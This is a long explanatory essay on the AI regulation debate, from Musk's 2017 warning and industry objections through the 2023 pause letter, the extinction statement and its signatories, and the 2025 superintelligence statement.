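Liability rules could have done little to prevent the disaster Musk feared. They encourage care because a company expects to pay for the harm it causes, but no company can pay more than it owns, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to sue. Liability also takes effect after the harm, which is the pattern Musk objected to.

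In one respect, the resolution supports Krzanich and Brooks's view that it was too early. Parliament was trying to act early, and its definition of a "smart robot" required "at least a minor physical support" but made the ability to learn optional. On a natural reading, this would have excluded a program that ran in a data centre and had no body of its own, although the liability proposals referred more broadly to robots and AI. The company leaders who signed the extinction warning in 2023 were building such programs.

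### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments can change its course cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories, workers have learned skills and customers have organised their lives around it, so change is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was an early British commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

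Krzanich and Brooks were worried about governments' ignorance at the start, while Musk was worried about their losing control later. Both problems are real, so the dilemma does not favour either side, but Musk also made a claim about the size of the later problem. In Collingridge's examples, a society that acts late suffers heavily for the delay but can still act, whereas an existential catastrophe would leave it no chance to. If Musk was right about that, governments should accept much more ignorance than usual when they make rules for AI, and therefore more rules that turn out to be mistaken.

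Collingridge himself advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. For AI in 2017, that would have favoured a body that collected information, or a reporting law that expired unless lawmakers renewed it, over a permanent system of permits. Musk was close to this position by August, when he said that insight should come before oversight. Intel took a similar view in a policy paper that autumn, writing that governments "should gain expertise in AI in order to make effective public policy". Both wanted the government to learn before it acted, but they differed over how urgent this was and whether the government should expect to impose restraints afterwards.

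A more serious weakness in Krzanich's position is that he did not say when the time for regulation would come, or what evidence would show that it had. Others in the industry have since differed widely on the timing. In January 2020 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said there was "no question" in his mind that AI needed regulation (Chan, 2020, *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence*). In July 2025, nearly eight years after Krzanich spoke, Paddy Srinivasan of the cloud company DigitalOcean said that companies still needed three to five years to innovate (Jones, 2025, *As EU cracks down on AI*).

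Krzanich's question depended on the state of AI in 2017. Lawmakers then had no small group of general-purpose models to point to, and "AI" covered everything from spam filters to film recommendations. Once such models existed, they were an obvious candidate for an answer to his question. The general worry about ignorance remains, because each new generation of systems may be dangerous in ways that existing rules do not cover.

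### Regulate uses, not research

Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI opposed Musk's call for regulation. "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming," he told Discover in July. He wanted better public information rather than a new regulatory body, and research on "AI guardians", AI systems that would check whether other AI systems obeyed the law.

By September he had something more constructive to say. Etzioni (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article for the New York Times, proposed regulating what AI systems do to people and not the field of AI itself. He offered three rules as a starting point:

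1. An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator. If a self-driving car runs a red light, its owner or maker cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software.
2. An AI system must make clear that it is not human, so that automated accounts cannot pass themselves off as people.
3. An AI system must not keep or reveal confidential information without explicit permission from the source. Etzioni was thinking of smart speakers that hear private conversations, talking dolls to which a child might confide something, and cleaning robots that map the inside of a home.

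These rules answer Brooks's question because each one specifies a behaviour that somebody would have to change. They also don't require anyone to define a dangerous system in advance. Etzioni admitted that the rules were "far from complete". He said he did not share Musk's view of AI's rate of progress, but he thought society needed to prepare either way.

Brooks later applied the same reasoning to weapons in an essay on his website. He argued that engineers could build swarms of killer drones without anything that practitioners would call AI, just as they had built precise cruise missiles. He concluded that a ban on AI in weapons would change nothing, and that people who object to what such weapons do should work to ban those actions instead. This is a good argument when the harm is easy to describe and several technologies can produce it. It doesn't apply well to loss of control, where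 the worry is about the AI system itself and no other technology would produce the same harm.

Walsh called Musk alarmist but still wanted regulation at once. He told Discover that governments should start regulating "the stupid AI we have today", by which he meant biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, the loss of privacy and the distortion of political debate. He doubted that technology companies could be left to regulate themselves, and worried about the market power of Google and Facebook. Krzanich also dismissed Musk's timetable, but his view otherwise had little in common with Walsh's.

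Etzioni's approach also met criticism from people who did not share Musk's fears. He and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, had published an article that summer asking whether governments should regulate AI. A reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *Eyes on AI* agreed that fear of existential risk did not justify regulating AI development as a whole. But it said the Etzionis had created a false impression that AI would need very little regulation, and argued that someone still had to monitor scientific discovery, which is close to the first job Musk gave his agency.

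The case for regulating uses answers Musk's claim about waiting only if harm begins when somebody uses a finished system and the first cases are small enough to learn from. Privacy violations and car crashes fit these conditions well, but a system could escape control inside its developer's laboratory before anybody put it to a use that the rules cover. Etzioni's first rule would make the developer responsible for the result, but for an existential catastrophe this has the same defect as the European liability proposals.

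The idea of regulating uses does not depend on how capable AI was in 2017, but it was much easier to apply then. Systems mostly did one thing each, so a lawmaker could write one rule for the car and another for the talking doll. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses in advance, and customers may find dangerous ones that the developer never considered. A regulator who looks only at uses will see many separate problems, when several of them may be easiest to prevent in the model itself.

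### Rules would cost benefits and competitiveness

Intel's *Artificial Intelligence: The Public Policy Opportunity* (2017) is the fullest statement of what a large technology company wanted from government that year. Intel asked for public money for research, test sites for self-driving cars, access to government data, and an end to unwarranted rules that keep data within national borders. It wrote that public policy "should lower or remove any barriers" between AI and its potential benefits. It expected AI to bring safer roads, earlier diagnoses and better harvests.

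The paper was less hostile to regulation than Krzanich's remark in Lisbon. "Oversight by regulators will be essential for society to trust AI," Intel wrote. Intel supported comprehensive privacy laws and wanted companies to be able to show regulators that they had proper processes. It also said governments should decide which uses of AI require an algorithm whose decisions people can explain. The two positions are compatible if Krzanich meant new laws specifically for AI and the paper mainly meant privacy law and accountability, but nothing he said in Lisbon indicated that distinction.

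Intel thought there was "still a long way to go" before AI matched human abilities across many tasks, and it did not mention extinction. It noted that some algorithms used hundreds of millions of adjustable parameters, which could make it impossible to trace how they had reached a result. Intel treated this as a problem of accountability and discrimination. People who worry about losing control of AI start from the same fact, because a developer who cannot explain what a system did will find it hard to predict what it will do next.

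The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body whose members included Intel, Google and Facebook, took a similar position in the AI policy principles it published in October 2017. It urged governments to look first at the policy tools they already had, and to be cautious about new laws, regulations or taxes that might impede AI. The council accepted that companies had a responsibility to develop AI safely, but it asked governments not to demand access to source code or algorithms as a condition of doing business. The kind of agency Musk wanted might have needed that access, because it would have started by gaining insight into what companies were doing.

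The World Economic Forum's *Can we afford to control AI?* (2017) argued that regulation might benefit large companies most, because small businesses are less well equipped to comply with it. The article added that the United States had deliberately avoided regulating the early internet, and that Musk's own PayPal had grown up under those conditions. In *Stick to cars and rockets, Elon*, Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, pointed to AI's uses in search, translation and medical diagnosis. He said these were only the beginning if people did not give in to "unwarranted paranoia".

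Light regulation did help internet companies like PayPal, but the comparison with AI is less helpful than it looks. No plausible failure of an online payment company would have ended civilisation, and Musk had raised the question of whether AI could.

The argument that regulation has drawbacks does not depend on how advanced AI was in 2017. Rules always have drawbacks, and the benefits that a bad rule could destroy grow as the technology improves. But these drawbacks have to be weighed against the danger. Musk could not win simply by saying that extinction would be infinitely bad, since the same reasoning would justify banning almost anything with a tiny chance of ending the world. His critics needed to believe that the danger was remote, as well as that AI had benefits, and they based their belief about the danger on the view that AI was still primitive.

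How much would have been lost depends on which of Musk's requests they were answering. A regulator that told every company to pause until the regulator was convinced could have delayed valuable products for years, but a government office that studied AI would have delayed almost nothing. It is hard to see which benefits Atkinson or Intel could have expected to lose because of such an office.

The part of the argument about international competition lasted best. In May 2018, on the day of a White House meeting on AI, Krzanich (2018) warned in *The U.S. Needs a National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* that China, India, Japan, France and the European Union had bold plans while the United States had none. He asked for research funding and government data, but said this was "not a call for a swarm of new laws and regulations". He argued that governments and industry should understand the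 concerns about privacy, security, ethics and jobs before enacting new rules.

Krzanich and Musk both described the pressure to compete. Musk saw it among companies and wanted a regulator to restrain them all, whereas Krzanich saw it among countries and concluded that his own should speed up. Neither proposed a way to bind other countries, though a paragraph in the European Parliament's robot resolution had encouraged countries to set standards together under the United Nations.

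## What changed between 2017 and early 2023?

In July 2017 Musk was almost alone among heads of large companies in asking governments to regulate AI because it might end civilisation. By the spring of 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were giving similar warnings. Altman had called for regulation in 2015 and Hassabis had signed the Asilomar principles, so the shift was not mainly due to people changing their minds. By 2023 people like them ran the companies that built the most capable AI, which could do far more than play board games. Older technology companies had meanwhile come to accept some regulation, for reasons unrelated to extinction.

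### What Congress and the states did

Musk's speech had no immediate legal effect. Five months later, on 12 December 2017, members of both parties introduced the first federal bill on AI policy, the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, in the House and the Senate. *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), the announcement from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, listed four concerns: jobs, privacy, bias and the competitiveness of American companies. It did not mention Musk or any danger to humanity.

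The House version of the U.S. *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* would have created an advisory committee in the Department of Commerce. Of its 19 voting members, six would have come from industry, six from civil society, five from research and two from labour organisations. The committee would have had 540 days to report, and the Secretary of Commerce would then have had 90 days to send recommendations to Congress. The committee could have held hearings and taken testimony, but the bill gave it no power to demand documents and placed no duties on developers. The committee could also have raised up to half its funding from donations, and the bill did not bar AI companies from donating.

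The bill defined artificial general intelligence as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person across a wide range of behaviour, and the committee was to advise on it. But the long list of subjects for study, which included rural opportunities and government efficiency, left out loss of control. The committee could have examined that only under a clause that let it add other matters. So the bill proposed the fact-finding that Musk had called the first order of business, but mostly on subjects other than those that worried him. Ryan Calo, the law professor who had dismissed Musk's fears that summer, called the bill "very thoughtful and timely".

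Even this modest bill did not pass. ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* records no action on the House version after its referral to a subcommittee in May 2018, and LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) lists the Senate version as dead. Congress provided for a similar advisory committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed the committee's first 27 members in April 2022, according to Nextgov's *27 Artificial Intelligence Experts First To Serve On Commerce Advisory Board* (2022). This was almost five years after Musk's speech.

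The governors did little more. KPBS reported in the week of the speech that Hickenlooper was looking into how states could respond. On 21 May 2018, Vermont's governor signed an act creating an AI task force (Vermont General Assembly, *H.378 (Act 137)*, 2018). New York, Alabama and Washington had set up similar groups by August 2019 to study AI and recommend how to regulate it (Vanian, *How State Politics Is Playing a Huge Role in Artificial Intelligence*, 2019), but Hickenlooper's Colorado was not among the four states.

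### From game-playing programs to language models

AI development sped up. In June 2017, a month before Musk spoke to the governors, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design that processes the words of a passage in parallel instead of one after another. This made it practical to train much larger networks on much more text. Developers used the design to build large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Predicting text well requires some grasp of its subject, so a single model can translate, summarise, write computer code and answer questions about medicine without separate training for each task.

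OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics, and GPT-4 scored about 86%. Random guessing would score 25%. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Although GPT-4's score was a comfortable pass, the legal scholar Eric Martínez later argued that the top 10% estimate was too high, partly because the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam once.

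These results undermined two of the arguments from 2017. Brooks had said that brilliance at Go implied nothing about general ability, which was true of AlphaGo but no longer described the best systems well. Krzanich had asked what anyone would regulate, and lawmakers could now point to a small group of general-purpose models. The results did not show that people would lose control of such models. Exam scores measure what a system can do, and the 2017 dispute was also about how a very capable system would behave if its developers had got its goals slightly wrong.

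### OpenAI takes investors, and Anthropic splits off

Large models need a lot of computing power, and in early 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Backers had committed $1 billion when OpenAI launched in 2015, but the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from others, according to OpenAI's account of its relationship with Musk (OpenAI, 2024).

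By OpenAI's account, they and Musk agreed that autumn to create a for-profit company, which could raise such sums. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and he withheld funding during the talks. When the others refused his terms, he suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, because he saw no other way to rival Google. He left in late February 2018, telling them their chance of success was zero. Within months of telling the governors that no company could slow down alone, Musk was trying to build a stronger competitor. That is consistent with what he told them, since someone who expects the race to continue regardless may well want to win it.

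This is OpenAI's version, which it published as the defendant in a lawsuit brought by Musk. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In its public notice of February 2018, OpenAI had given a milder reason for his departure, saying that Tesla's growing work on AI might create a conflict of interest. Fortune (2023) also attributes his exit to a power struggle.

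In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company inside the non-profit. The company could take money from investors but limited what they could earn, and Altman became its chief executive. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and announced in January 2023 that it would invest billions more. By then OpenAI, which had started out by promising to put everyone's interest above its own, had investors to repay and a product to sell.

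Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. He has since said that the group was convinced that models would keep improving with more computing power and that safety work had to accompany this. He had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, a paper on how learning systems can cause accidents, for example by pursuing badly specified goals.

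Much of the apparent change in industry leaders' views came from a change in who the leaders were. In 2017 most executives thought human-level AI was far away, so they had no reason to fear it or to stake a company on it. The few who thought it might come soon had reason to do both, and they were running the leading laboratories when language models succeeded. However, Zuckerberg and LeCun also ran a large AI laboratory throughout these years and remained sceptical of the danger.

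### Companies ask for rules on particular uses

Microsoft, Google and IBM began to ask for regulation before Altman and Amodei became prominent in the policy debate. The first was Microsoft, whose *Facial recognition technology* (2018) urged Congress in July 2018, a year after Musk's speech, to appoint a bipartisan commission of experts and then regulate the technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave three main reasons. Governments could use facial recognition to track people wherever they went, companies could use it to watch shoppers without their consent, and existing systems made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin.

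Smith also made an argument about competition that resembles Musk's. He wrote that if a few companies changed their practices, governments could buy from others, so only common rules would work. He did not say that anyone's survival was at stake. His questions for lawmakers were much more concrete than anything Musk had offered. He asked, for instance, whether shops should have to put up notices and whether police systems should have to meet a minimum standard of accuracy.

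In January 2020 Google and IBM also called for AI regulation, within days of each other. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, argued for it in the Financial Times and in a speech in Brussels. Drozdiak (2020) reported in *A.I. needs to be regulated* that he was worried about facial recognition and deepfakes, which are manipulated recordings. Pichai thought that European privacy law and existing rules on medical devices would already cover much of what needed regulating, but that self-driving cars would need new rules.

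IBM gave more detail. In *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, IBM proposed five duties that would grow stricter with the risk of each use:

1. Appoint an official responsible for trustworthy AI.
2. Assess how much harm a system could do, and keep records that others can audit if the risk is high.
3. Tell people when they are dealing with AI.
4. Be able to explain decisions that matter to someone's life.
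5. Test systems for bias before and after they go on sale.

IBM wanted less law than the word "regulation" suggests. It wrote that governments could encourage proper testing "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", and it suggested shielding companies from some legal liability if they followed recognised standards. Ryan Hagemann, one of the proposal's two authors, had asked in 2017 whether the world had reached "peak AI hysteria" and had criticised Musk for wanting strict rules in advance. IBM's proposal was consistent with those views. It applied to finished products in particular uses, much as Etzioni had recommended, and did not mention extinction.

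At Davos that same week, Smith said the world "should not wait for the technology to mature" before regulating AI, CIO Dive reported. Only 26 months earlier, Krzanich had given AI's immaturity as his reason for waiting. The European Commission took the same approach of regulating AI by use when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft banned a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models.

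The industry's position shifted in two steps, taken mostly by different companies. Between 2018 and 2022, large established firms accepted that governments should regulate AI because of concerns about bias, privacy and surveillance, which they could easily do without treating AI as an extinction risk. In 2023 the heads of the leading laboratories gave the risk of extinction as a reason for regulation.

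### Which explanations fit the dates?

Public pressure fits the first step well. Smith wrote in 2018 that an angry reaction on social media had made the issue urgent. Microsoft had a contract with the US immigration agency, ICE, which was then separating children from their parents at the border. In an old blog post, the company had mentioned that the agency might use facial recognition. Microsoft said that the contract covered only email and similar services. Employees at Amazon and Salesforce were protesting their own companies' work with immigration authorities.

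Evidence of public pressure over extinction is much weaker. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 38% in December 2022. The share rose to 52% in August 2023, after the company heads had issued their warnings, which may have caused some of the increase.

**Expected regulation** best explains the requests of January 2020. Pichai spoke a few weeks before the EU was due to publish its plans, on the day he was to meet Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner drafting them, who had already fined Google billions of euros. Chan suggested that Google hoped to prevent a broad crackdown, and noted that Pichai had made no specific proposals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) wrote that technology executives were embracing regulation "as long as the rules are written on their terms".

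IBM was fairly open about this motive. *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) quotes IBM's head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, as saying that if companies waited, governments would probably react to some incident with "prescriptive, top-down regulation". Like Musk, Padilla thought that regulation follows harm, but he was worried about bad rules rather than human extinction. The pressure to regulate came mainly from Europe, since the White House had just issued guidelines that stressed avoiding burdensome controls. This motive doesn't explain the second step nearly as well, because a company that only wanted mild rules on facial recognition or hiring software had little to gain by telling lawmakers that AI might kill everyone.

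**New evidence** fits that second step better, at least for people who changed their minds. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues have repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will outperform humans at every task. The combined forecast for a 50% chance barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the summer 2022 survey (2060). In autumn 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he likewise said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. Altman and Hassabis had already been concerned for years, so new evidence can explain only why they spoke more urgently and why others listened.

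**Commercial position** mattered to IBM, whose sales had fallen for five straight quarters when it made its proposals. Padilla said that meeting recognised standards could become a selling point. OpenAI had more to protect by early 2023, with a famous product, a large investor and a lead that a licensing system might help it keep. But Altman had asked for a new regulator before OpenAI existed, when he was investing in start-ups and had no obvious use for one. Commercial interest therefore poorly explains why he first wanted a regulator, though it could have affected which rules he asked for once he had a business to protect.

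## What did the two open statements of 2023 say, and who signed them?

In the spring of 2023, two non-profits published open statements about AI ten weeks apart. In March the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, asked companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which asked for no particular rule. Musk signed only the March letter, while Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the May statement.

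### The pause letter

The letter bears the date 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute made five demands:

1. All AI labs should immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be "public and verifiable" and include every important developer.
2. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.
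3. Labs and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".
4. Researchers should concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more trustworthy.
5. Developers should help policymakers build up the regulation of AI much faster.

The institute called for seven measures as a minimum. It wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, and watermarks to help people recognise synthetic material. It also wanted auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, public funding for safety research, and institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption. These requests were far more specific than anything Musk had asked of the governors in 2017. The institute did not ask for licensing,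 although certification would amount to licensing if a law required a certificate before release.

Only some of the letter's reasons concerned existential risk. It warned of machines that might replace humanity and of losing control of civilisation, but also of propaganda and the automation of all jobs. It added that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of computing power. The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI, like Intel's Krzanich in 2017, had not said how to tell when that point had come.

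Margaret Mitchell, an ethics specialist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute offered an answer on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that most researchers regard the total computation used in training as a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply above a compute threshold, but it did not give a figure.

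The length of the pause was another problem. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but it also seems too short to make frontier AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The institute conceded that its regulatory measures would take longer. Because the pause covered only training, a company could have used the six months to buy chips and collect data for an even larger training run afterward.

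The institute believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, which is the trap in the two-firm game. A verifiable pause would have exposed any firm that broke its promise, and a government could have penalised that firm under a moratorium. But the institute did not explain how outsiders would check what a company was training in its own data centres.

Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. According to Fortune (2023), it had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch on 29 March, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The total eventually passed 31,000. Engineers at DeepMind were among the early signatories, as Computing's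 *1000 researchers, CEOs* noted, although their chief executive was not.

Some of the early signatures were false, including those of LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, according to a Vice report cited in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute explained that somebody had shared the letter on social media before its planned release and people had maliciously added names. It then tightened its checks and said that all the names at the top of the list were genuine.

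### Objections to the pause

Altman responded on 13 April, speaking by video to an audience at MIT. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as saying that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, which it was not and would not do "for some time". The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he also objected that the letter left out other things OpenAI was doing "on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues. Still, he agreed with "parts of the thrust", and according to Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*, he said OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety before releasing it.

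Altman was right that a halt to training does not address new uses of existing models. But his remark about GPT-5 weakened his case. If OpenAI did not plan to train a successor for some time, a six-month pause would have done it little harm, as long as its rivals stopped too. The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could check, whereas OpenAI could change its plans at any time.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, told Reuters in early April, "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges." *'It won't solve the challenges'* (Pringle, 2023) reported that Gates did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or why they should. He thought AI had huge benefits and the task was to identify "the tricky areas". Musk had recently written that Gates's understanding of AI was "limited", the same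 word he had used about Zuckerberg in 2017.

The institute had partly answered Gates's question about who could stop, since it wanted all the key developers to pause and only a few companies at the time could train a model beyond GPT-4. Its answer about other countries was much weaker. Eight weeks later Gates signed the statement on extinction, so he doubted a pause more than he doubted the danger.

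Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the institute had cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they replied that the harms of "so-called AI" were already happening and resulted from what people and companies did with automated systems. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

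Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation had given the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, its largest listed donation. The institute answered that it cared about present harms too, and that nobody had to choose between present and future ones. The wider argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms outlasted the dispute over the pause. The ethics researchers' position did resemble Altman's on one practical point, since stopping the next training run would not fix problems caused by how companies use their existing systems.

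### Why people signed it

Newspapers generally treated the signatories as people who feared for humanity and wanted a six-month halt. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked signatories about their views for *Why They're Worried*, a university course paper. They sent 143 emails to early signatories, covering the first hundred with public addresses and nearly all those at MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person.

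Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some did not think a pause was the right step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the famous names gave the letter "a potential for public impact".

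They mostly wanted attention. Some hoped to reach developers, and Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others were addressing governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Their own worries ranged from misinformation and fraud to unemployment and the power of a few companies. A minority feared extinction. One of them, the programmer James Koppel, argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

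The respondents agreed that the free market could not be left to manage AI alone, but they differed widely over the remedy. Some wanted companies to disclose how they trained their models, while Vardi and two others raised the possibility of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

The sample was small, and people who answered the email may differ from those who ignored it. Many early signatories were experts the institute had approached personally, so they may not resemble the thousands who signed later. Still, the interviews are good evidence that the number of signatures does not measure how many people feared extinction or wanted the pause.

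### The six months after the letter

Musk said in June that he had not expected a pause either (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*).

By late September, when the six months were over, no leading lab had announced a pause and no government had imposed a moratorium. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. So for at least part of those six months, Google was doing the kind of training that the institute wanted to pause. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

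Musk was meanwhile founding a competitor. He had incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter, and he announced the company publicly in July. Its first chatbot, Grok, appeared in November. xAI said the model behind Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk could have trained it without breaking the pause he had called for. Whatever his motives, he had much less to lose from the pause than Altman did, because a halt above GPT-4's level would have held back OpenAI and Google while leaving xAI free to narrow the gap.

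The letter drew a great deal of attention to the risks of AI, but some people who shared the institute's fears came to regret it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he declined to sign the letter but was at first glad it existed. He calls that reaction a mistake, because opponents used the letter for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if they all wanted an immediate pause. He also thinks the letter weakened the effect of the statement that followed.

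### The statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman asked a US Senate committee for a licensing agency, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its only demand is that the world treat reducing the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it should with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war.

The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears by showing each of them how many others felt the same. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the text short because a longer one might bury the main message and "people might object to small details". He told Fortune he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policies. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place", the opposite of what Krzanich had told his audience in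 Lisbon in 2017. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so it avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

Even the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't imply a particular rule, because governments limit nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections but deal with pandemics largely through disease monitoring, vaccines and public health services. Someone who favoured a worldwide ban on frontier AI could sign the sentence, and so could someone who only wanted more money for safety research.

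The signatories included Hinton and Bengio. Company figures who signed included Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Mustafa Suleyman, head of the start-up Inflection AI. Two co-founders of xAI also signed, though Musk did not. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, noted that nobody from Meta had signed, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted LeCun's absence. The table compares the best-known company figures.

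| Name | Role in spring 2023 | Pause letter, March | Extinction statement, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter | Signed | Did not sign |
| Steve Wozniak | Co-founder of Apple | Signed | Did not sign |
| Emad Mostaque | Head of Stability AI | Signed | Signed |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | Did not sign | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | Did not sign | Signed |
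| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |
| Bill Gates | Co-founder of Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Head of Meta | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | Did not sign (false signature) | Did not sign |

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign the extinction statement because it did not require them to do anything. The pause proposed in the March letter would have immediately stopped their most important work. A lab head who signed that letter would also have come under pressure to stop first, with no assurance that the others would follow. So someone could sincerely believe that AI might cause extinction and still refuse to endorse the pause.

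Meyer, more cynically, suggested that the lack of detail attracted people like Altman because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting their future options. That may be part of the explanation, but Altman had just asked the Senate for a specific and fairly strong rule.

The same suspicion applies to the business leaders who signed in March. None of those named at the launch ran a lab with a model as capable as GPT-4, so the pause would not have interrupted their work either. In both cases, most of the company heads endorsed the statement that would have burdened them less. Mostaque signed both, and neither would have burdened him much.

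### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released another appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It was almost as short as the extinction statement but made a definite demand, a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban was to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

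The proposed ban on superintelligence was narrower and stricter than the 2023 pause. It would have left existing AI tools and most research alone, because it applied only to systems far more capable than any that existed. The 2023 proposal would have let labs resume training after six months, but the ban would have had no end date. Supporters of building superintelligence would first have had to persuade both scientists and the public.

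The institute reported almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month, and the number later passed 134,000. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, described a coalition of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Donald Trump's former chief strategist, Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser, Susan Rice. In a poll that the institute published with the statement, 64% of respondents agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo.

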